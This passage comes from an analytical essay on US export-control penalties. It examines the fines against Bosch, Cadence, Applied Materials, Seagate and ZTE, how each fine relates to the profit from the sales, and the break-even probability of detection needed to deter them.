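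Several people came close to catching the mistake. In September 2020, a supplier explained the rule to the subsidiary and warned that selling its products to Huawei might be illegal. A Bosch compliance officer in the United States sent a questionnaire that would probably have exposed the problem, but a senior manager replied that the team had no time for it during the chip shortage. In June 2023, a potential supplier cited Seagate's $300 million fine as a reason not to supply anything destined for Huawei. The subsidiary's managing director decided the supplier was unsuitable, and the sales continued for another 15 months.

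This reads like at least serious carelessness, and on paper BIS could have treated it more harshly. Half the transaction value is the top of the range for a self-reported case that is not egregious, so BIS probably classified it that way. It could in principle have reached the same figure by calling the case egregious and then reducing the amount. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes it as a mitigated fine for mistakes that weren't wilful.

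Bosch reported the violations while its own investigation was still under way, which also helped it with prosecutors. In its letter declining to prosecute, the Department of Justice (2026) cited the disclosure, Bosch's cooperation, its hiring of 66 more compliance staff and the size of the BIS fine. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), prosecutors found no aggravating factors.

Unlike most BIS orders, the letter also gives the profit on the sales, which was $11,430,098 before tax, a margin of about 16%. Bosch agreed to give up this profit, but doing so added nothing to the total it paid, because the two agencies credited its payments against each other. It paid $32,583,651 to BIS and $3,601,029 to the Treasury, which together equal the BIS fine. That is about 3.2 times its profit, so a fine of this size would make similar sales unprofitable on average only if the chance of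 paying it were above 32%, without allowing for any delay before the fine.

Under the caps that BIS dropped in 2024, the starting amount of the fine for 109 self-reported, non-egregious violations would have been at most $13.6 million, barely more than the profit.

### Cadence: a guilty plea and a shared bill

Cadence Design Systems, another Californian company, makes software and hardware for designing chips. One customer of its Chinese subsidiary, Central South CAD Center, was an alias of the National University of Defense Technology, which China's Central Military Commission supervises. BIS put the university on the Entity List in February 2015 over supercomputers believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*, the subsidiary sold or lent the customer about $45.3 million of products over the next five years.

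People at the subsidiary had plenty of reason to know who the customer was. In May 2015, one employee advised colleagues to be careful about the customer's name because the subject was "too sensitive". Staff named the university in invitations to training events, and technicians worked on equipment installed on its campus. Finance staff at the parent company noticed that nearly a decade of credit checks had turned up almost no trace of the customer, but approved further business anyway.

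Cadence's American lawyers discovered the connection in September 2020 and stopped the sales. The company then transferred previously supplied software and chip designs to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer that one employee described as "the same customer".

BIS fined Cadence $95,312,000 in July 2025, which was probably at or near the legal maximum. The fine is about 2.1 times the stated value of the exports, $45.3 million. It can exceed twice that value because the total covers only the first 56 of the 61 charges, and because the fixed sum raises the ceiling on small sales above twice their value. BIS gave no value for the other five charges, which concern Phytium and unauthorised software downloads by three listed companies. Allowing for both points, the ceiling is at least about $93.6 million.

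BIS suspended half of its penalty against Cadence and agreed to credit that half once Cadence paid its criminal fine. The law firm Paul, Weiss puts the criminal part at about $117 million, made up of a $72 million fine and the forfeiture of $45 million, the full value of the unlawful exports. Cadence cooperated only partially and received a 20% reduction, according to GRC Report's *Cadence to Pay Over $140 Million & Plead Guilty*. The $72 million fine is consistent with a starting point of $90 million, twice the value of the exports, reduced by 20%.

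Before credits, the civil and criminal amounts against Cadence come to about $212 million. The combined total after credits was just over $140.6 million, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025). That matches the BIS fine plus the forfeiture, so the criminal fine added nothing to the total after credits.

### Comparing the three cases

| Company | Transaction value | BIS fine | Penalty multiple | Total paid to all agencies | Total as a multiple |
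| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bosch (2026) | $72.4 million | $36.2 million | 0.5 | $36.2 million | 0.5 |
| Applied Materials (2026) | $126.3 million | $252.5 million | 2.0 | $252.5 million | 2.0 |
| Cadence (2025) | $45.3 million, excluding five charges | $95.3 million | 2.1 | $140.6 million | 3.1 |

Self-reporting is the clearest difference between Bosch and the others, but it can explain only part of the gap. Self-reporting alone halves the maximum starting amount, while the multiple Applied Materials paid was four times Bosch's. The rest of the gap presumably reflects how serious BIS thought each case was.

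Applied Materials and Bosch both relied on bad advice from their own compliance staff, so knowledge of the law doesn't distinguish them very well. The goods and customers probably mattered more. Applied Materials sold chipmaking tools to China's leading foundry after a direct warning from BIS. Bosch sold sensors for phones and cars. BIS might have licensed some of these, because it was reviewing applications for less advanced telecoms products case by case. With only three cases and no published calculations, nobody outside BIS can say how much each factor affected the fines.

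A company that does not report its violations will not necessarily be fined a high multiple of the value of the sales involved. Seagate did not report its sales to Huawei, and its 2023 fine was only about 0.3 times their value.

### Proposals to raise the ceiling

Two weeks after the Applied Materials settlement, the head of export enforcement at BIS told Congress that the maximum fines are "not enough to punish and deter bad actors" or to make companies take compliance seriously (Peters 2026, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*). He contrasted the fixed sum of about $374,000 with the roughly $1.2 million the government can charge for each unlawful arms export.

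That comparison matters only for small sales. The average Applied Materials shipment was worth about $2.3 million, so its ceiling was around $4.5 million. For large companies, what matters is whether twice the transaction value is enough, and Peters has a better case on that point. BIS fined Applied Materials the maximum, so it could not have gone higher on those charges even if it had thought the company expected to make more from keeping SMIC as a customer than it would ever pay in fines.

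Two bills would raise both parts of the ceiling. The House bill, *H.R. 5853* (2025), from Representatives Keith Self and Michael McCaul, would increase the fixed sum to $1.2 million and the multiple of the transaction value from two to four. Senators John Kennedy and Andy Kim introduced a matching bill in 2026. In a press release, *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement* (2025), Self argued that violators should pay "a price that actually hurts". Neither bill appears to have become law. In June 2026, the federal regulations still listed the old fixed sum, and the BIS guidelines still put the ceiling at twice the transaction value.

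If Congress passed either bill, the maximum fine in a case like Applied Materials' would rise from $252.5 million to about $505 million. The change would have much less effect in a case like Bosch's. In non-egregious cases, BIS's guidelines base the starting amount on the transaction value rather than the statutory ceiling, so the limits on that amount would stay at 0.5 and 1 times the transaction value unless BIS rewrote the guidelines. Bosch's fine was about a quarter of what the law already allowed, so something other than the ceiling kept it low, as in Atkinson's pollution cases.

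Both bills also apply only to violations committed after they become law. Applied Materials made its last charged shipment attempt in July 2022 and settled in February 2026. With a similar delay, a higher ceiling passed in 2027 might not affect a published fine until about 2030.

Peters asked for more staff as well as larger fines. His office had $87 million in fiscal year 2025. The administration proposed a 123% increase for 2026, and Congress provided some additional money.

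### The claim of an eighteen-fold increase

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in November 2026 that Commerce had brought monetary penalties for export-control violations to new highs, "representing an eighteen-fold increase over the Biden administration". The claim appeared in a joint statement about Megaspeed, a Singaporean company under investigation over suspected diversion of advanced chips. The departments gave no totals or dates, and they didn't say whether they were comparing total fines, yearly fines or the average fine per case.

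The claim is very hard to reconcile with the totals for the two administrations. BIS's fines against Cadence, Applied Materials and Bosch come to about $384 million. A $1.5 million fine against Exyte Management, which Peters mentioned in his testimony, brings the total to about $385.5 million. The Biden administration fined Seagate $300 million in a single case. Eighteen times the Seagate fine would be $5.4 billion, about 14 times the $385.5 million total.

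For those four fines to be an 18-fold increase, the Biden-era figure would have to be about $21 million. The departments might have left out Seagate, chosen one quiet year for comparison, compared averages, or included cases that aren't counted here. The claim can't be checked without their figures, so it isn't reliable evidence that the typical fine is 18 times larger.

A few cases would dominate almost any version of the comparison. Applied Materials accounts for about 65% of the four-case total, and adding Cadence brings the share to 90%. Without Applied Materials, an eighteen-fold increase based on these four fines would shrink to about six-fold. Peters reported $192 million in criminal and administrative penalties for the enforcement office in fiscal year 2025, and Cadence's share, after credits, would be about half.

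Comparing administrations by the date of each fine also credits the later one with work that may have started earlier. All the shipments in the Cadence, Applied Materials and Bosch cases took place before January 2025. BIS dropped its old caps in September 2024, when Biden was still president, and that change probably made a fine as large as Bosch's possible.

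## A fine measured against profit: Seagate's sales to Huawei

In April 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling hard disk drives to Huawei without a licence. BIS called this the largest standalone administrative penalty in its history. The case is useful for measuring deterrence because BIS compared the fine with the profit from the sales, which it rarely does.

The foreign direct product rule began to cover sales to Huawei on 17 August 2020. Seagate was one of only three companies that could make hard drives at the time. The other two soon announced that they had stopped supplying Huawei and would not resume without permission from BIS. Seagate kept supplying Huawei, and on 14 September its chief financial officer told a conference that the company didn't think it needed a licence.

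BIS's *Order Relating to Seagate Technology LLC and Seagate Singapore International Headquarters*, which includes the charging letter, lists 429 unlicensed sales up to 29 September 2021. The sales totaled 7,420,496 drives worth $1,104,732,205. The smallest was a single drive for $96.50, and the largest was 211,840 drives for $47.1 million.

Seagate gained a lot of business by continuing to sell to Huawei. A Huawei executive put the company's purchases from Seagate at more than $600 million in 2020, up from less than $400 million in 2019. In December 2020 the two companies signed a three-year cooperation agreement that gave Seagate priority over Huawei's other suppliers, although no other company was still selling Huawei hard drives. Under a second agreement in March 2021, Huawei promised to buy at least 5.2 million drives that year. Seagate also approved more than $1 billion in temporary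 credit for Huawei between January and September 2021, including a $350 million line that took only minutes to approve.

### The dispute over what the rule covered

BIS sent Seagate a proposed charging letter on 29 August 2022. Seagate replied that the drives were not subject to American export rules and that it had done nothing prohibited, according to the South China Morning Post's *Seagate sold hard drives to Huawei, breaking export rules, US alleges*. The drives were made in China and Thailand and contained too little American content for the rules to cover them on that basis. A source quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *US says Seagate may have flouted laws with Huawei deals* (2022) said Seagate had applied for licences for other products when it thought it needed them.

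The dispute was over which machines counted as a "major component of a plant" under the rule. Seagate looked only at the last stage of manufacturing, while BIS looked at every stage. When BIS issued the rule, it wrote that it considered any listed equipment involved in production "essential".

On that reading, the drives fell under the rule because of two sets of machines that Seagate used well before final assembly. A laser system inspected the disks for tiny pits, bumps and particles, and a group of other machines etched and deposited thin films to make the parts that read and write data. Both sets came from suppliers using controlled American technology.

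The law firm Simpson Thacher considers several of the rule's terms vague and thinks it could be hard to tell when a machine counts as a major component of a plant. A legal note on JD Supra describes BIS's reading as broad and aggressive. Seagate therefore had an argument that its sales were lawful, but also good reason to doubt it. Its two competitors had stopped selling to Huawei, as had chipmakers such as Micron and STMicroelectronics. On 27 January 2021 the supplier of the etching and deposition machines warned Seagate in writing that products made with them might need a licence to go to Huawei. Seagate made about three-quarters of the unlawful sales by value, roughly $850 million, after that warning.

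In the settlement, Seagate admitted the conduct BIS described and agreed not to dispute the allegations in public. It also gave up its right to a hearing and to judicial review, so no judge ruled on BIS's interpretation. In a statement published by Converge Digest, the company said it had believed it was complying when it made the sales.

Seagate made little secret of supplying Huawei, and BIS could learn of the sales from a public conference. The "chance of being caught and fined" therefore depended, unusually, on whether BIS would apply the broad reading to hard drives and how hard it would pursue a large American company that disagreed. Seagate couldn't know either in September 2020. There is no evidence that its executives estimated these odds, but a company in the same position would include them in p, the probability in the deterrence condition.

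### The fine on each measure

The fine was about $40 per drive, and the average drive sold for $149. The table below compares the total fine with several larger sums. The company figures come from the accounts reproduced in edgar.tools' *Seagate Technology Holdings plc*. Seagate's fiscal years end around 30 June.

| Measure | Amount | Fine as a share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of the sales | $1.105 billion | 27% |
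| Statutory ceiling | About $2.2 billion | 14% |
| Net profit from the sales, as estimated by BIS | Below $150 million | More than 200% |
| Seagate's net income, fiscal 2021 | $1.314 billion | 23% |
| Seagate's net income, fiscal 2022 | $1.649 billion | 18% |
| Seagate's revenue, fiscal 2023 | $7.384 billion | 4% |

The exact ceiling is slightly more than twice the value of the sales, because the limit for the smaller sales was the fixed sum, then $353,534 per violation, which exceeded twice their value. The five largest sales alone had a combined ceiling of $326 million, so BIS could have imposed the whole fine without charging the other 424 sales.

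BIS very probably classed the case as egregious. Under the caps BIS dropped in 2024, the starting amount for 429 non-egregious violations would have been at most about $107 million. Simpson Thacher also thinks BIS's view of the ignored warnings was a significant reason for the size of the fine.

The penalty for an egregious case could have started at the full $2.2 billion, and BIS has not explained how it arrived at $300 million. The untested legal theory may explain some of the reduction, since a judge who rejected it could have left BIS with no penalty and made the rule harder to enforce against other companies.

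Seagate's finances may also have influenced the size of the fine. The company earned $1.3 billion in fiscal 2021 and $1.6 billion in fiscal 2022, the two years in which it made the sales. Demand had fallen by the time of the settlement, and Seagate lost $529 million in fiscal 2023, including the $300 million fine. It ended that year with $786 million in cash, so it could not have paid $2.2 billion at once from its own funds. But it had spent about $3.8 billion buying back shares in fiscal 2021 and 2022, which suggests it could have paid a much larger fine over several years.

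Bosch reported its own sales to Huawei, while Seagate did not report its sales and kept selling after a supplier warned it. Yet Bosch's fine was larger than Seagate's relative to both the sales and the profit on them.

### What chance of a fine would have deterred the sales

BIS said the fine was "more than twice" its estimate of Seagate's net profit from the sales, which puts that estimate below $150 million, or less than 13.6% of the sales. BIS did not publish the estimate or explain how it was made. Seagate's overall net profit was 12.3% of revenue in fiscal 2021 and 14.1% in fiscal 2022. Applying those margins to the Huawei sales gives $136 million to $156 million, so BIS may have used a similar method.

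The settlement didn't require Seagate to give up its profit separately. With a gain of $150 million and a fine of $300 million, the break-even probability is:

p = G/F = 150/300 = 50%

Because $150 million is an upper limit on BIS's estimate, the exact figure for Seagate is slightly lower. If BIS had imposed the maximum penalty of $2.2 billion, the break-even probability would have been about 7%.

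These figures treat the fine as if Seagate had paid it at the time of the sales. But it is paying in twenty quarterly instalments of $15 million, which began on 31 October 2023 and end on 31 July 2028, nearly seven years after the last sale. Discounted to April 2023, when the company settled, the instalments were worth about $230 million at an annual rate of 10% and about $261 million at 5%.

Comparing the fine with the profit requires discounting it by about two more years, to March 2021, the midpoint of the sales. This reduces its value to $188 million at a 10% discount rate and $236 million at 5%. The break-even probability rises to 80% and 64%, respectively.

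This calculation is uncertain because Seagate may have paid interest on the penalty, which would offset some of the benefit of paying late. The order provides for interest under a federal debt-collection law. Seagate's accounts show payments to BIS of $45 million in fiscal 2024 and $60 million in fiscal 2025. These are exactly the amounts of the three and four instalments due in those years, so Seagate either paid no interest or recorded it elsewhere.

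### What net profit leaves out

Gross profit is probably a better starting point than net profit for estimating what Seagate gained, because it deducts only the cost of making the goods. Net profit also deducts a share of costs such as research, administration and interest, most of which Seagate would have paid whether or not it sold to Huawei. Seagate's gross margin was 27% in fiscal 2021 and 30% in fiscal 2022. At those margins, the Huawei sales earned roughly $300 million to $330 million in gross profit, about as much as the fine or slightly more.

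| Fine | Break-even probability if the gain was $150 million | Break-even probability if the gain was $300 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $300 million, with no delay | 50% | 100% |
| Instalments discounted at 5% ($236 million) | 64% | None: the sales pay even if a fine is certain |
| Instalments discounted at 10% ($188 million) | 80% | None: the sales pay even if a fine is certain |
| Full ceiling of $2.2 billion, with no delay | 7% | 14% |

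The right-hand column, the more pessimistic one, may overstate the gain because Seagate could have sold some of these drives to other customers. In December 2020 a senior leader said a shipment to an American customer had been reduced because Seagate had "moved supply to support China". When its factories were full, Seagate could sell a drive to Huawei only by not selling it to someone else, so it gained only the difference in profit between the two sales. BIS did not say how many drives Seagate diverted from other customers, so the true gain could be above or below $150 million.

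Seagate also gained a stronger position with a large customer. Its two agreements with Huawei covered joint development of new technology and early access to new products, and they could have brought in sales for years if the rules had loosened or BIS had accepted Seagate's reading. That prospect was part of the attraction in 2020, but a fine based on past profit does not account for it. Little came of it, because Seagate stopped shipping in September 2021, less than ten months into the three-year agreement. The following month, Republicans on the Senate commerce committee published a report finding that Seagate had probably shipped restricted products to Huawei.

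The sales also led to costs that BIS did not impose. According to Bloomberg Law's *Seagate Reaches $175 Million Investor Settlement on Huawei Sales* (2026), Seagate agreed to pay $175 million to investors who accused it of hiding that the sales broke the export ban. Their lawyers asked the court for preliminary approval on 29 May 2026. Adding the settlement to the fine gives $475 million before discounting, and a break-even probability of 32% on a gain of $150 million.

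A government can't count on investors to add to its fines in this way. They sued over what Seagate told them, so a company that clearly disclosed the legal risk might have made the same sales without facing such a claim. Much of the money also passes from current shareholders to earlier ones, and some people will belong to both groups.

Seagate's share price is a weaker guide to the cost. Rosen Law Firm, which represents investors in lawsuits, reports that the shares fell by $2.44, or 3.88%, during trading on 20 April 2023, the day after the announcement. Across about 207 million shares, that fall removed about $500 million in market value, more than the fine. But it was measured at one point in a single day, and other news may have contributed. Investors had also known about the charging letter since October 2022, so the price probably already reflected some of the expected fine.

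### The suspended denial order and the payments in 2026

The settlement includes a five-year denial order, which BIS suspended. Seagate has factories in the United States and relies on American equipment abroad, so an active order would threaten far more of its business than the fine does. BIS can activate the order if Seagate misses a payment or fails to complete and submit three audits of its export compliance on time. Seagate's *Form 8-K* (2023) states that BIS will waive the order after five years if the company meets these terms.

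A new unlawful sale would not trigger the suspended order. If Seagate sold to Huawei again but kept up its payments and audits, BIS would have to bring a new case to punish it. The order therefore mainly helps BIS collect the fine. The audits may do more to prevent a repeat, because Seagate must give BIS the export records for any actual or potential violations they uncover. An outside consultant had to conduct the first audit, but Seagate conducts the other two itself.

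The deadlines for two of the three audits have passed. The outside audit, covering 2021 to 2023, was due in May 2024, and the first internal one, covering 2024 and 2025, was due in May 2026. The last is due in July 2027. The results are not public, and there is no public sign that BIS has activated the denial order.

Thirteen instalments, totalling $195 million, had fallen due by the end of October 2026, leaving $105 million. Seagate still listed its ability to make the payments on time among the matters it was forecasting in *Fiscal Q3 2026 Highlights*, its results for the quarter ending around March 2026. The waiver depends on full payment, but the last two instalments, worth $30 million, fall due after the five-year suspension ends on 19 April 2028.

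Seagate should have little difficulty paying the $60 million it owes BIS each year. Demand from data centres lifted its net income to $3.18 billion in fiscal 2026, according to Pulse 2.0's *Seagate Reports $1.29 Billion Q4 Profit And $3.18 Billion Fiscal 2026 Profit*. At that rate, it earns the annual payment in about a week.

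## Loss of access to suppliers as a penalty: ZTE, 2017 to 2018

Seagate's denial order has stayed suspended, but in April 2018 BIS activated a similar one against ZTE, then China's second-largest telecoms equipment maker, which relied on American firms for many of its chips. ZTE's main operations stopped, and within three months it had paid $1 billion to get the order lifted, more than the $892 million it had paid in 2017 to settle the case that led to the order.

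### Selling American parts to Iran

The scheme began in early 2010, when ZTE started bidding for two contracts to build mobile and landline networks in Iran. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *ZTE Corporation Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay Over $430.4 Million*, each contract was worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Both required American components, which ZTE couldn't lawfully send to Iran without a licence.

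ZTE planned to buy the American parts and supply them to Iran through another company, Beijing 8 Star, which it financed and controlled. ZTE called 8 Star an "isolation company". But 8 Star had no record of buying or shipping anything, and ZTE did both itself. It packed the American parts in containers with its own equipment and left them off the customs forms. In September 2011, four senior managers signed a memo proposing more isolation companies.

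Reuters exposed the trade in March 2012, and American investigators opened a case that lasted five years. ZTE temporarily stopped sending new American equipment to Iran. In November 2013, after a meeting chaired by the chief executive, it made plans to resume through a different shell company. Shipments continued until early 2016, while ZTE lied to its outside lawyers, who unknowingly gave investigators false assurances that the shipments had ended.

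The lawyers had hired forensic accountants to check ZTE's records, so ZTE set up a team of 13 employees to remove all trace of the later sales. It also had the team's emails deleted automatically every night. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary of Commerce Wilbur L. Ross, Jr. Announces $1.19 Billion Penalty*, each member signed a confidentiality agreement with a penalty of 1 million yuan, about $150,000, for disclosing the work. ZTE also knowingly made 283 unlawful shipments to North Korea.

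On 7 March 2016 BIS put ZTE on the Entity List, mainly because of two internal documents that described the scheme. ZTE began correcting its false statements on 6 April. The threat to its supplies may have prompted the corrections, but ZTE also had little hope of hiding the scheme once BIS had the documents.

### The basis of the 2017 penalty

ZTE settled with three agencies in March 2017 and pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and making a false statement.

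| Part of the penalty | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Criminal fine (Justice) | $286,992,532 |
| Forfeiture (Justice) | $143,496,266 |
| Sanctions penalty (Treasury) | $100,871,266 |
| BIS fine, payable at once | $361,000,000 |
| **Total paid** | **$892,360,064** |
| BIS fine, suspended for seven years | $300,000,000 |

ZTE shipped about $32 million of American goods to Iran and paid about 28 times their value. That multiple exaggerates how harsh the penalty was compared with those of Cadence and Applied Materials, because the $32 million covers only the American parts. ZTE gained the contracts, which it couldn't have fulfilled without those parts.

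BIS did not publish a formula for its $661 million share, but the legal maximum gives some idea of the basis for the figure. The emergency-powers law that governed the case capped the fine for each violation at about $289,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. The 2018 Act has the same rule with a higher fixed sum. ZTE admitted 380 violations, which at the fixed sum alone would have supported a fine of only about $110 million. To reach $661 million within the cap, BIS must have counted transactions worth at least about $275 million.

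BIS therefore probably based most of its fine on the value of the Iranian business. The breakdown of the 380 violations is consistent with this. Of these, 283 were for the North Korean shipments, 96 were for the cover-up, and the remaining one was presumably for the conspiracy to supply Iran. Unless the North Korean shipments were very large, that one charge must have been the basis for most of the $661 million.

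If the transactions were worth at least $275 million, the $892 million that ZTE paid was at most about 3.2 times their value. Cadence's total was 3.1 times the value of its transactions, so the two penalties may have been similar in proportion.

ZTE's profit from the scheme is harder to estimate. Forfeiture usually takes the proceeds of a crime, so the $143 million that ZTE forfeited is a possible stand-in, though it may overstate the profit. If ZTE gained that amount and then lost it, the remaining $749 million was the fine in the deterrence condition, and the break-even detection probability was:

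p = G/(F + G) = 143/(749 + 143) = 16%

In 2010 ZTE's managers could have thought their chance of being caught was lower than that. They could hardly have thought so in 2013, when they decided to resume shipments during a criminal investigation. Either they were very confident that the cover-up would work, or they weren't weighing the expected penalty against the gain.

Investors seem to have worried more about ZTE's access to American technology than about the fine. The Global Legal Post's *Chinese telecom giant ZTE pleads guilty to Iran sanction violations* reported that the company's Hong Kong shares rose 7.4% on news of the settlement, which ended a year of doubt about whether it could keep doing business with the United States.

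### The false letters about 39 employees

The settlement suspended two penalties, the $300 million fine and a seven-year denial order. BIS could activate either or both if ZTE broke the terms during a seven-year probation. Those terms barred further export violations and required ZTE to submit six audit reports and answer BIS's questions truthfully.

ZTE had already misled the government before signing the settlement agreement. BIS's order in the Federal Register (2018) describes two letters from ZTE, sent in November 2016, during the investigation, and July 2017, during the probation. In these letters, ZTE said it had disciplined or would discipline 39 employees and officials with a role in the violations, through measures including letters of reprimand and bonus cuts of 30% to 50%.

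In February 2018 BIS asked for each employee's current job, pay and bonuses. The following month ZTE admitted through its lawyers that the letters contained false statements. It had not issued the promised reprimands, and all but one of the employees had received their 2016 bonuses. ZTE then sent the reprimands and offered to deduct the money from the 2017 bonuses of those who still worked there, as far as Chinese law allowed.

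BIS activated the denial order on 15 April 2018. It considered collecting the suspended $300 million instead, but reasoned that if paying $892 million had not made ZTE truthful, the smaller sum was "unlikely to lead to the company's reform".

The order can look out of proportion to the offence, because ZTE had misled the government about bonuses and reprimands, and BIS did not accuse it of any new unlawful export. But BIS had limited means of checking what a company in Shenzhen was doing, so it relied on ZTE's own reports. ZTE had also lied to investigators for years, and it lied again in the July 2017 letter while on probation.

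The settlement allowed a denial order of up to seven years, so BIS could have cut ZTE off for a few months and kept the rest of the penalty in reserve. Instead, it chose nearly the full term. The ban was to last until 13 March 2025, according to Covington's *Department of Commerce Activates Denial Order Against Chinese Telecommunications Company ZTE* (2018).

### What the order prohibited

A denial order is stricter than being on the Entity List, because the company may not apply for a licence or use one that somebody else holds. BIS's wording for such orders also bars the company from negotiating for, ordering, buying, receiving, storing, using or financing anything subject to US export rules, and from benefiting in any other way from a transaction involving such items.

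The restrictions covered ordinary goods as well as sensitive ones. *Commerce Suspends Export Privileges of Chinese Telecom Giant ZTE* (2018), an alert from the law firm Wiley, noted that American producers could no longer supply ZTE with even off-the-shelf parts or commercial software. Most such products normally need no licence for export to China.

According to Steptoe's *ZTE Denial Order Imposed*, the order also restricted third parties from dealing with ZTE, directly or indirectly, in certain activities covered by the US rules. ZTE couldn't get around the ban by having a distributor in another country buy American chips for it, because the distributor would risk a penalty too.

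American companies supplied an estimated 25% to 30% of the components in ZTE's products, including Qualcomm chips and Corning glass in its smartphones, according to JD Supra's *BIS Activates Export Denial*. ZTE depended on American suppliers more than that share suggests, because it couldn't sell a phone without a processor.

### What the ban cost ZTE and its suppliers

ZTE announced on 9 May 2018, less than four weeks into the ban, that its major operating activities had ceased. Caixin Global's *ZTE Faces Renewed US Scrutiny Over Alleged Venezuela Bribery* (2025) puts ZTE's net loss for the first half of 2018 at 7.8 billion yuan. ZTE had made a profit of about 2.3 billion yuan in the same period of 2017.

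Most of that loss came from the $1 billion payment (about 6.5 billion yuan), which ZTE recorded in the same half-year. ZTE's result worsened by 10.1 billion yuan year over year. Subtracting the payment leaves about 3.6 billion yuan, or $550 million, as a rough estimate of what the first eleven weeks of the ban cost. This estimate includes anything else that went wrong in those six months and leaves out the effect of customers who left later.

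The business recovered fairly quickly. ZTE lost about 7.8 billion yuan in the first half of 2018 but about 7.0 billion yuan over the whole year, which means it made a profit of roughly 0.8 billion yuan in the second half.

Shareholders lost more than the accounts suggest. ZTE suspended trading in its shares after the order and resumed it on 13 June, when investors already knew the terms of the new settlement. The Hong Kong shares fell that day from HK$25.60 to HK$14.96, or about 42%. The $1 billion payment came to less than HK$2 for each of ZTE's roughly 4.2 billion shares, so it explains less than a fifth of the fall. The rest probably reflected lost business, the possibility that the ban would return, and other news from the two months when trading was suspended.

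The ban also hurt American companies that had done nothing wrong. A ZTE official told Reuters in May 2018 that the company had paid more than $2.3 billion to 211 American exporters in 2017. At that rate, the 89-day ban would have interrupted about $560 million of sales, although ZTE may have made some of those purchases later. Acacia Communications, a Massachusetts maker of optical components, earned about 30% of its 2017 revenue from ZTE. Its shares fell more than a third the day after BIS signed the order.

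### How ZTE got the ban lifted

President Trump intervened on 13 May, four weeks after the order. He wrote on Twitter that he was working with President Xi Jinping to give ZTE "a way to get back into business, fast", and that too many jobs in China had been lost. The United States was negotiating a trade deal with China at the time. BIS and ZTE signed a new settlement on 7 June, which took effect the next day.

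Many members of Congress objected. On 18 June the Senate passed its annual defence bill with an amendment that would have restored the ban. For several weeks, ZTE faced the prospect of paying $1 billion for access that Congress might take away again. In July, negotiators from the two chambers dropped the amendment and kept only limits on government purchases and use of ZTE equipment.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Superseding Settlement Agreement* (2018) raised ZTE's civil penalty from $661 million to $1.761 billion. ZTE had already paid $361 million of this in 2017. It had to pay another $1 billion within 60 days and place the remaining $400 million in escrow at an American bank within 90 days.

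The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would lift the ban only after ZTE had paid $1 billion and placed another $400 million in escrow. ZTE did both in about five weeks, and the BIS *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018) ended the ban on 13 July. Seagate's penalty was less than a third as large, but it was given more than five years to pay and never lost access to its suppliers.

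The agreement also gave BIS an unusual degree of influence over how a foreign company ran itself:

- ZTE had to replace the entire boards of the parent company and its subsidiary ZTE Kangxun within 30 days. It also had to dismiss all senior leaders at or above the level of senior vice president, and any other executive responsible for the violations.
- BIS would choose a "special compliance coordinator" to monitor ZTE for ten years at the company's expense, with a staff expected to number at least six. The coordinator reports to BIS as well as to ZTE's chief executive and board, and has access to staff, records and facilities related to export compliance.
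- ZTE had to submit nine audit reports, up from six, and accept checks in China on where American goods ended up. For recent transactions, an existing understanding between the two governments about such checks would not apply.
- ZTE had to publish the export classification of every product and component it handles that is subject to US export rules, and report any Chinese government ownership in detail.

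Under the 2017 settlement, BIS relied on ZTE to say whether it had punished its staff, and ZTE lied in its letters. To address this weakness, BIS had the senior managers removed in 2018 and placed a monitor of its choice inside the company. ZTE can still withhold documents it considers Chinese state secrets if it tells BIS how many there are and describes each one.

### Escrow and the new suspended ban

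The suspended $300 million in the 2017 settlement was only a promise to pay. If ZTE had refused, BIS would have had to pursue a Chinese company for the money or threaten it with the denial order. The $400 million is already in the United States, and the bank must immediately hand over whatever amount BIS demands.

Escrow also costs the company money even if it never breaks the terms. If the account earned nothing and ZTE could have made 5% a year elsewhere, locking up $400 million for ten years would cost it as much as a fine of about $154 million in 2018. At 10% a year, the equivalent fine would be about $246 million. Any interest on the account would reduce these figures.

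BIS also replaced the original denial order with a suspended ten-year order, which it can activate at any time during a ten-year probation ending in June 2028. The denial period would start when BIS finds a breach, so a finding in early 2028 could cut ZTE off until 2038. ZTE would receive notice and a chance to respond, but it has waived any right to appeal. BIS can also revoke export licences in which ZTE has an interest.

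Almost any export violation by ZTE would trigger its suspended order, as would a false answer to BIS or a failure to cooperate with the coordinator. Seagate's suspended order is much narrower, and a new unlawful sale would not trigger it.

### What ZTE's payment reveals about the value of access

Losing access to suppliers deprives a company of goods or technology it needs to operate, whereas a fine takes a fixed sum and leaves it free to keep trading. The cost of lost access grows with time and depends on how easily the company can find substitutes, so the company may not know the total when the penalty begins. Suppliers and customers bear some of the cost. The government collects nothing, but it can bargain by offering to restore access.

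ZTE's case shows how much this bargaining power can add to a penalty. A false letter involves no sale, so BIS could have fined ZTE at most the fixed sum for each one, then about $295,000. Even if BIS had charged a separate violation for each of the 39 employees, the maximum would have been about $11.5 million. BIS got ZTE to agree to pay $1 billion by cutting off its supplies.

Of the $1 billion, BIS could already have demanded $300 million, the suspended penalty that the new settlement replaced. The extra amount ZTE paid to resume buying was therefore closer to $700 million, plus the cost of the escrow and the monitoring.

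ZTE would probably have paid considerably more than $1 billion to end the ban. If the ban cost it $550 million in the first 76 days, it was losing about $7 million a day. At that rate, paying $1 billion was worthwhile if it shortened the ban by more than about four and a half months, and the ban had almost seven years left. The daily loss would have changed as ZTE either found other suppliers or collapsed, but $1 billion doesn't look like its limit in either case.

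The payment is therefore better evidence of the minimum value to ZTE of regaining its supplies than of the maximum. ZTE accepted the deal, so the supplies were presumably worth at least what it gave up. The United States may have asked for less than it could have got, because President Trump wanted ZTE back in business and had a trade deal to negotiate. His public support also gave ZTE a reason to expect better terms if it held out, which would have reduced what it was willing to give up.

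It is also unclear whether the deal reflected what ZTE was willing to pay for access or what the Chinese government was. The government had its own reasons to want ZTE to survive, including the jobs that Trump mentioned, and may have been prepared to help it. A private company without government support might have valued access just as highly but been unable to raise the money.

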